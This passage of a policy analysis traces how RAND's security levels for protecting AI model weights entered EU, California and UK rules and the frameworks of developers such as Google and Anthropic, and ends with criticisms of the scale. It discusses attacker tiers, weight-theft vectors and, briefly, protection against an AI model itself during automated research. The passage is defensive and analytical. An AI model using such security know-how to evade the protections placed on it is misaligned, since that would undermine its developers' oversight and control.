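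Earlier complaints changed some details. The joint industry paper had raised concerns about disclosing where weights are stored, and from the third draft onward the register was described as "secure internal". The paper had also objected to dedicated devices, which remained as an example in the third draft but were dropped from the final text. However, the drafters kept whole sections on stored weights and access that the companies had wanted deleted.

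Parts of the appendix resemble later company frameworks. Google, for example, appears to have combined a RAND level with material from the Code. Its SL2+, from April 2026, is meant to protect against insiders and non-state outsiders, the two groups that the Code requires every signatory to consider. SL2+ also includes a review of training data for tampering, which appears in the Code but has no counterpart in RAND's benchmarks. Version 3.1 of Google's framework uses the phrase "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which is the title of the appendix's third part.

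The Code exempts a model from all its security commitments if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is sound when the downloadable model is better at everything dangerous, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing the other one. But the exemption doesn't specify whether a company should compare the models overall or one capability at a time. An overall comparison could exempt a model that is worse than the downloadable one at programming and mathematics but better at biology, leaving its more dangerous biology capabilities unprotected.

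### What the Commission receives

RAND's report still appears once in the final text. Before a signatory releases a model, it must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The Model Report must state the Security Goal, describe all the security measures and explain how they meet the goal. It must also cover how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives "the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report" as an example.

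RAND's report is the only guidance the Code names at this point. The drafts also cited ISO 27001 and several NIST publications, but the final security provisions omit them. But the citation doesn't require companies to align with RAND. A company could compare its measures with an international standard and discuss RAND's levels only briefly, or not at all.

The company must also justify each departure from the Code's own list, so the AI Office receives an account of which measures the company has replaced and why the replacements work. Readers of Google's framework get no such account. The office can ask about a missing control without the company revealing the gap to potential thieves. The public benefits less, because the full report goes to the regulator.

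At least seven of the twelve developers in METR's 2025 survey signed the safety and security chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The French developer Mistral also signed the Code. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it has not committed to defining a Security Goal in the Code's terms.

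The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). From 2 August 2026, its powers were to include demanding information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls. For models already on the market when the rules took effect, enforcement was to begin in 2027, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) by the technology law society SCL. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the Code about a year before the Commission could penalise a developer for inadequate security.

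### California and the US government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure rather than a particular level of protection. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not mention RAND's levels or rank attackers by their resources.

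A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 by following a framework that describes modest security. But the state can fine a developer for violating its own framework, so the law can also make a voluntary promise to reach SL3 enforceable. Companies may remove details from the published framework to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity, which limits how closely the public can check such a promise.

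SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so under this definition a developer would not have to report even a theft by a crime syndicate until that harm occurred.

Federal guidance on protecting weights has been voluntary. In April 2024, the National Security Agency and its partners published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advises organisations to isolate the storage of weights and harden the interfaces used to access them. It came out weeks before RAND's final report, too early to use RAND's detailed benchmarks. That July, NIST released a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which made managing the risk of model theft one of seven objectives for developers. NIST published a second draft in January 2025. The NIST institute that wrote it later became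 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The US government came closest to binding rules on weights through export controls. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to many countries. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, except those with openly published weights. The rule mainly governed where a company could deliberately send its weights, while RAND's levels concern theft. The two overlap when weights are stored in a foreign data centre, and the department attached security conditions to some approvals for such centres. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

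### The United Kingdom

British guidance on securing model weights dates from the same time as RAND's scale. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* in October 2023, before an international summit on AI safety and seven months before RAND's final report. This non-binding guidance described practices that leading developers could adopt, including securing model weights.

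DSIT then turned to AI security in general, consulting between May and August 2024 on a voluntary code that it wanted to make into a global standard. It published the *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code covers many kinds of AI systems, including ones like a retailer's chatbot, so a security level designed for the world's most valuable models would suit few of the organisations that use the code.

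Under the British code, each organisation should evaluate the threats to its own system and manage the risks. Developers should also give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and check outside suppliers before working with them. These precautions are sensible at any RAND level, but the code has no graded levels showing how much more a developer should do when its model becomes more dangerous.

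The table compares the successive EU texts with the British code and California's law.

| Document | Date | Use of RAND's levels or attackers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, first draft | November 2024 | Sets no security level | None, as a draft |
| EU Code, second draft | December 2024 | Names the SL3 benchmark, and SL4 or above as an aim against states | None, as a draft |
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | January 2025 | Sets no graded levels | Voluntary |
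| EU Code, third draft | March 2025 | Names the SL3 goal as a minimum, and SL4 against OC4 attackers | None, as a draft |
| EU Code, final text | July 2025 | Names types of attacker without ranking them, and cites RAND's report as an example of guidance | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | Names no level and doesn't rank attackers | Binding on large developers, which must publish a framework and follow it |

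## Industry bodies, think tanks and contractors that carried the levels to developers

No law required developers to use RAND's levels, and the EU Code dropped SL3 before any company had to meet it. The levels reached developers mostly through people and voluntary documents. Developers' security staff advised RAND while it wrote the scale, and outside groups later repeated it in templates, draft standards and policy proposals. The link is documented where a developer cites RAND in its framework. An outside group's influence is plausible but unproven if the only evidence is that it had the right contacts or published something first.

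### Developers' staff among RAND's experts

Interviews were a primary source for RAND's final report, particularly for the benchmarks. RAND divided the interviewees into six groups.

| Group | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at such companies | 4 |
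| Government national security staff specialising in information security | 6 |
| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 |
| Insider threat experts | 2 |
| **Total** | **32** |

RAND's conclusion gives the total as 31 rather than 32, a negligible difference. Of the 32 experts, 14 (44 percent) were current staff of frontier companies, and including former staff raises the figure to 18 (56 percent). The companies that outsiders would later grade on the scale therefore had a large part in shaping it, although RAND decided how to use their advice and noted that not every expert supported every conclusion.

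RAND thanked 18 experts by name, along with others who preferred to stay anonymous. It did not list their employers, but other sources show that three of them ran security at Anthropic or Google. Jason Clinton was Anthropic's chief information security officer in late 2023, when VentureBeat interviewed him. He had joined nine months earlier after 11 years at Google. Vijay Bolina held the same post at Google DeepMind from December 2019 to August 2025, according to The Org's professional profile, *Vijay B*. Phil Venables held the same post at Google Cloud in March 2024, according to a Cloud Security Alliance conference announcement, *Google Cloud’s CISO Phil Venables and Mandiant CEO Kevin Mandia to Headline* (2024).

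Google also thanked Bolina as one of 26 contributors to Google DeepMind's first framework. The framework's citation of RAND's interim report proves that Google drew on RAND's work. RAND had shown its experts tentative scores, so Bolina may have known more about the levels than the interim report revealed. But Google did not describe what each contributor did, so his part in the choice to use RAND's work is only a reasonable guess.

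Anthropic's link to RAND is documented even earlier, in its September 2023 policy, which mentioned RAND's "forthcoming" report. Someone at the company must therefore have known about the work before RAND published any of it. Clinton is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic did not name the person.

Few people worked on securing AI companies at the time. Jeffrey recalled being one of the two people, both part-time, on Anthropic's security team in 2022. That year, Jeffrey and the researcher Lennart Heim wrote a post about problems that information security could help solve, including protecting companies from states. RAND later thanked Heim for helping with its report. In such a small field, the same names recur in documents from different organisations. The table shows four people who are thanked in at least two of three documents. The third document is the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and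 colleagues.

| Person | Post | RAND's final report, 2024 | Google's first framework, 2024 | Draft SL5 standard, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijay Bolina | Security chief at Google DeepMind until August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jason Clinton | Security chief at Anthropic, later deputy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Phil Venables | Security chief at Google Cloud, later an investor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jarrah Bloomfield | Formerly at Google, later at Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |

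Personal contact was not always necessary. Magic, the programming start-up, based its planned measures on RAND's recommendations and cited the report, although its staff have no known connection to RAND.

### METR's template

METR, the evaluator that introduced the concept of safety frameworks, offered developers wording they could copy. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is written from the point of view of a hypothetical developer, with blanks for a real developer to fill in. METR put it in the public domain and supplied the first version, from April 2025, in English, French and Chinese.

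That version followed the third draft of the EU Code. When the final Code dropped SL3, METR revised the template to match. The revision, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, is dated 13 August 2025.

| | April 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for all covered models | At least SL3 goals | A security goal that names the attackers to stop |
| Models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks | SL3 | SL3 |
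| Models that help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons | SL3 | SL3 |
| Models that automate or accelerate AI research | SL4 or higher | SL3 or higher, with protection against insiders and the model itself |

In both versions, the developer would need this security before developing a model with the capability. METR's example was stricter than Google's framework, which at the time recommended SL2 for weapons.

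METR lowered the security level for AI research but also changed which models it covers. In April, the level applied to a model that could roughly double the rate of progress, or effectively replace entry-level researchers at a fraction of the cost. In August, it applied to a model that could complete, half the time, machine learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours. A less capable model can reach the August threshold, so a lower level makes some sense. METR had also acknowledged in April that the measures for SL4 and above "have not yet been developed", so a developer who copied the text would have promised security measures that nobody knew how to implement.

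The acknowledgement remained in August, but METR also listed SL3 and SL4 as examples of "industry best practices". This overstated their status, since Thiergart estimated that most leading developers had not yet reached SL3.

METR did not present the template as its view of an ideal framework, and warned that the example protections might be insufficient. No developer is known to have adopted the SL3 wording. METR's documented influence on Google was on responsible scaling, which means matching protections to dangerous capabilities. In its first framework, Google thanks METR for its expertise on that subject but cites RAND for the security levels.

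### The Frontier Model Forum and Irregular

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. The Forum began a series on security with *Foundational Security Practices*, an issue brief that drew on its members' publications and on discussions with their security experts. The brief recommends combining ordinary security practices with ones designed for frontier AI, and treating training and everyday use of a model as separate problems. The Forum aimed to record approaches its members agreed on, so information flowed from developers to the Forum at least as much as the other way.

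The Forum also published a series on putting safety frameworks into practice. The third report, *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), covers protections built into models and products, such as filters and user monitoring. It leaves out organisational security, which most of RAND's measures address.

The Forum may have helped spread the vocabulary by giving security staff from rival companies a place to compare practices. Of its founders, Google and Anthropic name RAND levels in their frameworks, but Microsoft and OpenAI do not.

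Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, had a more direct connection to RAND through its chief executive, Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report with Nevo and others. The security company tests AI models for developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. On its website, Irregular presents the report as a way for developers' security teams to update their view of the threats and plan their defences. Jeffrey thanked both RAND and Pattern Labs in early 2024 for their work on protecting AI companies.

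Through this work, Irregular was often in contact with the people who would have to apply the levels. The work also gave the company a commercial interest in the levels' spread, because RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for an elite outside team to attack the system, a service that security companies sell. Neither Google nor Anthropic credits Irregular with influencing which level it chose. Lahav helped write the scale, but there is no documentation that his company helped persuade developers to use it.

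### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force is the most organised effort to turn a RAND level, SL5, into something developers can build. It began in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. Its leaders were Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, and Lisa Thiergart, who had founded the technical governance team at MIRI, an AI safety research organisation, according to the institute's *Lisa Thiergart*.

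The group wants US developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding they need it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The preparation would take years, because a company can't get a secure building or redesign a chip in six months. The institute thought that, without a special effort, developers would probably automate AI research before they reached SL5.

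Thiergart described a group of about 40 people in May 2025. By March 2026 its technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and people from data centre companies. A separate group of senior figures, including government officials and decision-makers at AI developers, advised on strategy.

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues released version 0.1 of an SL5 standard. It keeps RAND's definition of the attacker but proposes a new design. Developers would keep the most dangerous models in "weight enclaves", small isolated areas inside a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would sit in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Data too large to send under that limit would have to travel on encrypted disks or similar media. The group acknowledged that this could make it impossible to train one model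 across several distant sites.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what a company must add or change. OpenAI already aligns its security with that catalogue and could adopt parts of the draft without first switching systems. The first version focuses on measures that take years to arrange. Reaching SL5 would take many other controls, most of which the group left for later versions.

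Thiergart and colleagues thanked 19 people by name, noting that the list was unfinished and that being on it did not mean endorsing the whole document. Eight were current or former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, including Clinton, Bolina, Venables, Bloomfield and OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. Irregular's chief technology officer and another Irregular employee were also thanked.

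Developers helped write the SL5 draft, but there is no sign yet that it changed their frameworks. The versions that Google and Anthropic published over the following months still recommended nothing above SL4. OpenAI's new framework in May named no RAND level, even though the company's security chief had contributed to the draft.

The draft also suggests a higher security level than Google or Anthropic does for the same danger, because it is meant mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research.

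The group has since come to work more closely with developers. Thiergart now heads a technical organisation called Security Level 5, which is building prototypes of SL5 data centres "in coordination with frontier AI labs", according to a profile at MATS, a research training programme. Another MATS page, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, describes work on the next version of the standard and on voluntary industry standards with NIST and developers. Both descriptions are the group's own, and neither names the developers involved.

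### Policy institutes and forecasts

Think tanks and forecasters mostly use the levels as shorthand for how secure a company's weights are. In May 2025, Thiergart told a conference audience that most of them had probably read RAND's report, and suggested that governments might reward companies for reaching a given level, for instance with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, the fictional leading developer is working towards SL3, and SL4 and SL5 are still far off.

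RAND's lead author, Nevo, also promoted the scale. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, a US policy institute, Nevo called for a national programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and support shared between them. The aim was to give the government and industry the option of SL5 if it became strategically important. Nevo wanted to protect AI systems from sabotage and malicious changes as well as theft.

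Such publications made the levels familiar to policymakers and gave critics a standard for judging developers. The Future of Life Institute used the levels to criticize OpenAI, but OpenAI did not adopt one afterwards.

Several of these outside people and groups were connected to RAND or to the developers. Nevo wrote the original report, and Thiergart's group worked with the companies' security staff. Their use of the levels is therefore weaker evidence of independent acceptance than it might seem from the number of publications.

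### Who paid for RAND's work

RAND discloses that "gifts from RAND supporters" funded the report but does not name the donors, so readers can't use the disclosure to check for a conflict of interest involving a particular donor. RAND's general policy is to disclose the source of funding for published research, and it says it guards against conflicts of interest through staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure.

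Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) was a large donor to RAND at the time. The grant-maker, financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who co-authored the interim report on model weights, could decide how to spend both gifts.

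Open Philanthropy listed four uses for the second gift: a policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China, and a research fund on emerging technology and security. The research fund could have paid for the work on weights, but no public document confirms that it did. Support continued after the final report, with a further $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

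Politico examined these ties in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had been a key influence on President Biden's executive order on AI. Politico also linked Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a co-author of both the interim and final reports, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The order required developers of powerful models to tell the government how they protected the weights, though the requirement VentureBeat quoted does not mention a security level.

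RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday responded that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

There were also personal and financial ties to Anthropic. RAND thanked Holden Karnofsky for helping with the editing, review or strategy of its final report. According to VentureBeat, Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's chief executive and was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Moskovitz owned a stake in Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he transferred it to his charity in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

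These ties give readers a reason to want the report's donors named, but they do less to explain which companies adopted the levels. Google has used RAND's scale the most, while the reported ties are between RAND's funder and Anthropic, which preferred its own ASL labels for more than two years.

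## Why developers converged on an outside vocabulary

Only Google and Anthropic are known to name a RAND level in their safety frameworks. Four other developers describe the attackers they mean to stop in similar terms. This section considers why several developers grade security by attacker and why only two use RAND's names for the grades.

RAND's levels may suit safety frameworks better than older security standards do. A common scale may also help competitors ask each other for the same protection, or make a company's promises more believable to governments and the public. Or companies may have adopted the levels because doing so required little of them. Several of these reasons could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about who would adopt the levels and in what form.

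### Fit with safety frameworks

RAND's scale fits developers' safety frameworks partly because RAND wrote it with them in mind and built on what developers had begun to do. RAND observed that developers often defined the levels in their policies by attacker but had "not yet defined concrete plans for security measures", and it offered its own levels as a rough blueprint. Anthropic had consulted RAND's researchers for its 2023 policy, which already separated state from non-state attackers.

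Most older standards grade something else.

| Standard | Applies to | What its grades measure |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Any organisation | How thoroughly the organisation manages cyber risk, in four tiers |
| ISO 27001 | Any organisation | No grades; an auditor either certifies the management system or doesn't |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for US agencies | How much harm a breach could do: low, moderate or high |
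| CMMC (Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification) | US defence contractors | Mainly how sensitive the government's information is, in three levels; the third adds protection against advanced attackers |
| SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) | Software packages | How hard it is to tamper with the software while it is being built, and how reliable the record of its origin is |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems | The attacker's methods, resources, skills and motivation, in four levels |
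| RAND's security levels | AI model weights | The attacker's resources and access, in five levels |

ISA/IEC 62443 graded security by type of attacker before RAND did. Its lowest level covers casual or accidental violations, and its highest covers skilled, highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. RAND cited it as an example of a prescriptive standard for a narrow field. That field is equipment such as turbines and assembly lines, where the main worry is disruption. The standard also gives no figures for an attacker's staff or budget. An AI developer would have had to rewrite much of it to address the theft of files.

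FedRAMP, like a safety framework, starts from how much harm a failure could do, whereas RAND's scale is based on attackers. The difference matters most for models that help people make weapons. Google accepts that a leak of such a model's weights could be highly damaging, so a scale based on harm would put the model in its top grade. Google recommends SL2 on the grounds that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be skilled attackers, an argument that makes sense only on a scale based on attackers. RAND's scale therefore let Google recommend much less security than a scale based on harm would have required.

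A company can use RAND's scale and the older standards together, because RAND sorted several of the standards' grades into its own levels. A US government model for zero-trust networks has four stages, from "Traditional" to "Optimal", and RAND assigned one stage to each level from SL1 to SL4. RAND also listed CMMC Level 3 as a future measure for SL3.

Google had its own alternatives. It protects its models under its Secure AI Framework, which has six core elements, such as automated defences and risk assessment, but no levels. It also created SLSA, so it knew how to write a public scale that others would use. Its first safety framework contained its own security levels, which Google later replaced with RAND's.

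Google commented most clearly on how well RAND's scale fits in version 3.1, when it discussed automated AI research. The scale fits this case poorly because some of the danger comes from the model itself. Google conceded that RAND had not designed the scale for this case but called it the "most useful reference in this area". Google could have described a goal in its own words if it had needed a close fit, but it settled for the best scale available, which it was already using elsewhere in the document.

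The fit between RAND's levels and developers' needs better explains why developers grade security by attacker than why they use RAND's names. Microsoft, G42 and xAI describe the attackers they mean to stop without citing RAND, and OpenAI doesn't grade its security by attacker.

### A common scale for competitors

In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google described some of its protections as recommendations "for the industry collectively". It warned that its adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google had removed that warning by version 3.1, but it still expected its recommended security levels to be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applied them.

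Google is only partly right, because partial adoption achieves a lot against thieves who attack companies independently. In the earlier example, each of four companies has an independent 30 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a year. If all four cut that risk to 5 percent, the chance of at least one theft falls from about 76 percent to 19 percent. If only three do, it still falls to about 40 percent. Partial adoption achieves much less against a state that wants any one of the four models, because the state can attack the weakest company.

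If companies use RAND's levels to coordinate, we would expect them to name the levels mainly where protection is expensive, since acting alone puts a company at the greatest disadvantage there. Both adopters do this to some extent. Google also names lower levels, but it repeats only in its SL4 recommendation that the whole field must adopt the level. Anthropic names SL4 only in its recommendations to the industry. Both companies recommend roughly SL4 for models that can automate AI research, and the common scale makes that agreement easy to see.

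Anthropic also describes the problem as one of collective action. It says in version 3.4 of its policy that developers may have very different views of what counts as good protection. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to do so. But it expects to often lack the information to tell whether its promises about competitors apply. A common scale would help only if companies also showed how they had reached a given level.

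The main evidence against coordination as a motive is that Google left out RAND's measures. A company that wanted its competitors to reach SL4 would have good reason to specify what counts as SL4. Most competitors have also not responded in the same terms.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, rejected this motive for safety frameworks in general. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post of personal views, Karnofsky wrote, "I don't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem", and did not consider better coordination a key goal of such policies. One reason was that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity.

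This seems to conflict with Anthropic's own account of a collective action problem. The two are compatible if Anthropic wants a government or another outside body to impose the recommendations instead of relying on competitors to agree. Anthropic wrote in the policy that third-party oversight of all relevant developers was probably the best way to implement its recommendations. If that is its aim, its reference to SL4 may be meant more for regulators than for competitors.

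### Credibility with regulators and the public

Karnofsky's account gives some support to this reading. One original goal was to test practices that governments could later require, because regulation would be easier if many major developers had adopted a safeguard or agreed that it was important. Another was to build a shared understanding of the risks and possible safeguards.

An outside scale serves these goals better than a company's own label because the company can't redefine it, as Anthropic did ASL-3. According to Karnofsky's post, even people at Anthropic disagreed about what ASL-3 meant. Some thought it had to stop technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others thought the company was aiming for a lower level of security.

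The timing only partly supports the idea that companies named RAND's levels to satisfy regulators. If they had, they should have done so more while the EU was considering SL3 and less after it dropped the idea. Google's timing partly fits. It adopted the levels in February 2025, between the two drafts of the EU Code that named SL3. In September, two months after the final Code left SL3 out, Google removed RAND's name from its tables and kept the reference in a footnote. But Google recommended only SL2 for weapons while the drafts called for SL3, which makes it less likely that it was trying to satisfy the drafters. Anthropic first named SL4 in February 2026, when neither the EU Code nor California's law mentioned a RAND level.

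Naming security levels only partly satisfied the Future of Life Institute. It criticised OpenAI for not naming one, but it also pointed out that Google had not specified the measures behind the levels it named.

Customers may find standards that come with certificates more convincing than RAND's levels, which have none. METR quotes a passage in which Amazon cites a key management service certified at Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US standard for encryption products. A customer can check that certificate without knowing anything about AI. This may help explain why OpenAI, which sells to businesses and governments, also cites general standards.

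### Imitation and shared staff

Companies can also adopt the same practice without each deciding that it works best. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become similar because governments and powerful partners press them to conform, because they copy each other when they are unsure what works, and because their professional staff share training and contacts.

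Government pressure has made safety frameworks more common without making RAND's levels a standard part of them. OpenAI and xAI left the levels out even when they wrote frameworks with California's law in mind.

Imitation also explains the similarity of developers' frameworks better than their use of RAND's levels. GovAI noted that many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Anthropic named no RAND level until 2026, so they could not have copied one from it. They could have copied one from Google after February 2025, but none of the other ten developers in METR's December 2025 survey had done so.

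The evidence that shared professional contacts spread RAND's vocabulary is somewhat better. Security chiefs from Google and Anthropic advised RAND, and these are the two companies that name its levels. But contact alone isn't enough to make a company adopt the terms, since OpenAI's security chief contributed to the draft SL5 standard and OpenAI still names no level.

### Low cost

If companies adopted the levels because doing so demanded little of them, they would likely have left out the security measures, kept the right to accept weaker security, and avoided promising a level they might soon have to reach. Google did the first two.

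Anthropic's history is stronger evidence, because its wording changed as the burden of meeting the requirement came closer. Under its old policy, the company expected to require ASL-4 security for its most capable future models. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood this to mean protection against state-backed theft. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The old policy also created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities.

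Anthropic had used its own label for the standard it expected to require of itself. It then replaced that requirement with a recommendation that the industry meet RAND's SL4, which Anthropic would not promise to meet itself.

Karnofsky credited the ASL-3 standard with prompting a concerted effort on security at Anthropic, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, but worried that this focus had led the company to neglect less glamorous work that protects against many kinds of attack. Because taking a promise seriously can draw effort away from other security work, Anthropic has reason to be careful about promising SL4.

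Research on voluntary standards in other industries suggests another way to test whether developers named RAND's levels mainly as an easy way to look responsible. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme run by the US chemical industry. They found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. NVIDIA and Naver, which give little or no detail about weight security, don't name a RAND level. If looking responsible were the main motive, developers with little else to show should have been eager to name one.

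Adopting RAND's scale required little of a company, but a vague promise would have required even less and given critics no named level to compare with the company's actual security. Google raised its recommendation for weapons to SL2+ after California's law had made specific commitments riskier. The change may have required little of Google, but a company that wanted as few obligations as possible would have left the text alone. The light requirements removed a reason to refuse the levels, but Google and Anthropic must have had some other reason to want them.

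### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The evidence suggests that developers grade security by attacker mainly because this approach fits the problem, and that Google and Anthropic adopted RAND's levels only as goals or recommendations because doing so required little of them. It doesn't show whether the companies sought coordination or credibility, because a company would recommend SL4 to the whole industry in much the same words whether it hoped to persuade competitors or regulators. With only two adopters, the choice of RAND's names could have depended on a few security staff who happened to know the work.

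Google's reason for removing RAND's name from its tables is also unclear. The company may have wanted a looser connection to the scale, or it may have assumed that readers already knew what "Security level 2" meant.

Internal drafts from 2024 would help most. They could show whether Google considered another standard before it dropped its own security levels, who proposed RAND's, and whether anyone objected to the cost of the measures. Records of meetings between companies could show whether they discussed adopting the same level.

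Google's future decisions could also provide evidence of why it adopted the levels. Suppose it develops a model that can automate AI research. If it wants to use the levels to coordinate the field, it will probably press competitors to reach SL4 and offer evidence of its own progress. If it adopted the levels because they were easy to adopt, it is more likely to decide privately that its existing security is adequate because competitors' security is no better.

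If a regulator required a different scale, companies that used RAND's levels for credibility would have little reason to keep them, but those that found the levels useful for deciding which attackers to stop would probably continue to use them internally, even if their public documents used the regulator's terms.

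## Criticisms of RAND's levels as a common standard

A security team that uses RAND's levels privately can adapt them wherever they fit badly. Companies that share the levels as a common standard have less freedom to do this, because a level is useful for comparing two companies only if both mean the same thing by it. Much of the criticism comes from people who work on AI security themselves, including RAND's own experts and the task force drafting a standard for SL5.

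### One ranking for many kinds of attacker

RAND's ranking assumes that each tier has every ability of the tiers below it. A disgruntled engineer doesn't fit, because RAND puts him in OC3 even though he may have less money and less hacking skill than the lone professional in OC2. The ranking works only for OC3 as a group, because RAND scored each attack by whichever member of the tier is best at it. This scoring treats OC3 as a single attacker with a crime syndicate's tools and a senior researcher's access, though few real attackers have both.

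However, a syndicate that bribes the engineer does have both, and RAND thought such bribes were likely to work. RAND (2024) also pointed out that the defences overlap, since reducing the risk from employees reduces the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. It advised readers to pick the tier that fits best and adjust their defences where their own attackers differ from those in the tier.

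That advice works for a single company but not for a standard, as Google's SL2+ shows. The step from SL2 to SL3 is so large that Google and Anthropic are at different points between the two levels.

| Standard | Well-resourced outsiders who are not states | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL2 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Google's SL2+ | Extra measures, with no stated degree of protection | Extra measures, with no stated degree of protection |
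| Anthropic's ASL-3 since May 2025 | Most covered | Covered only if they cannot get access to systems that process weights |
| RAND's SL3 | Can likely stop them | Can likely stop them |

Calling both companies' standards "about SL2.5" would hide the difference that matters most to someone worried about a leak by staff. Giving each standard two ratings would show that difference, with one for the strongest outsider a system should stop and one for the most trusted insider. The scale would be harder to remember, but a regulator could see at once what each company had left out. The problem is smaller at the top of the scale, because an intelligence agency can hire hackers, recruit employees and break into buildings in the same operation.

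### What a scale for theft leaves out

RAND's 2024 levels cover only the theft of weights. RAND said at the time that a developer also has to protect its other secrets, keep its models from being altered and keep them running. Criticism of this narrow scope therefore applies less to the report than to frameworks that use its levels for risks it excluded.

RAND filled one of the gaps in July 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weight security. A company might choose WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. A higher level for insights than for weights would make little sense, because each insight level includes the measures of the matching weight level, and stolen weights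 can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

Twenty experts rated the attacks for the new report, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The resulting list of 44 attack vectors has fewer kinds of ordinary hacking and more kinds of spying than the 2024 list.

| Category | Weights, 2024 | Insights, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digital intrusion | 15 | 10 |
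| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **38** | **44** |

RAND counts 38 of the 44 vectors in the new list as carried over, though it evidently regrouped some, since the list has a separate entry for seduction but none for password cracking. The six new vectors include former employees, people who get a researcher to talk, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. Any of these could reveal an idea, though none would let a thief steal a terabyte of weights.

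The measures therefore mainly limit how many people know the whole of a secret. RAND calls this compartmentalisation, and it gets stricter at each level from ISL2 upward.

| Level | Division of knowledge | Examples of other added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | None | Software that detects intrusions on important devices |
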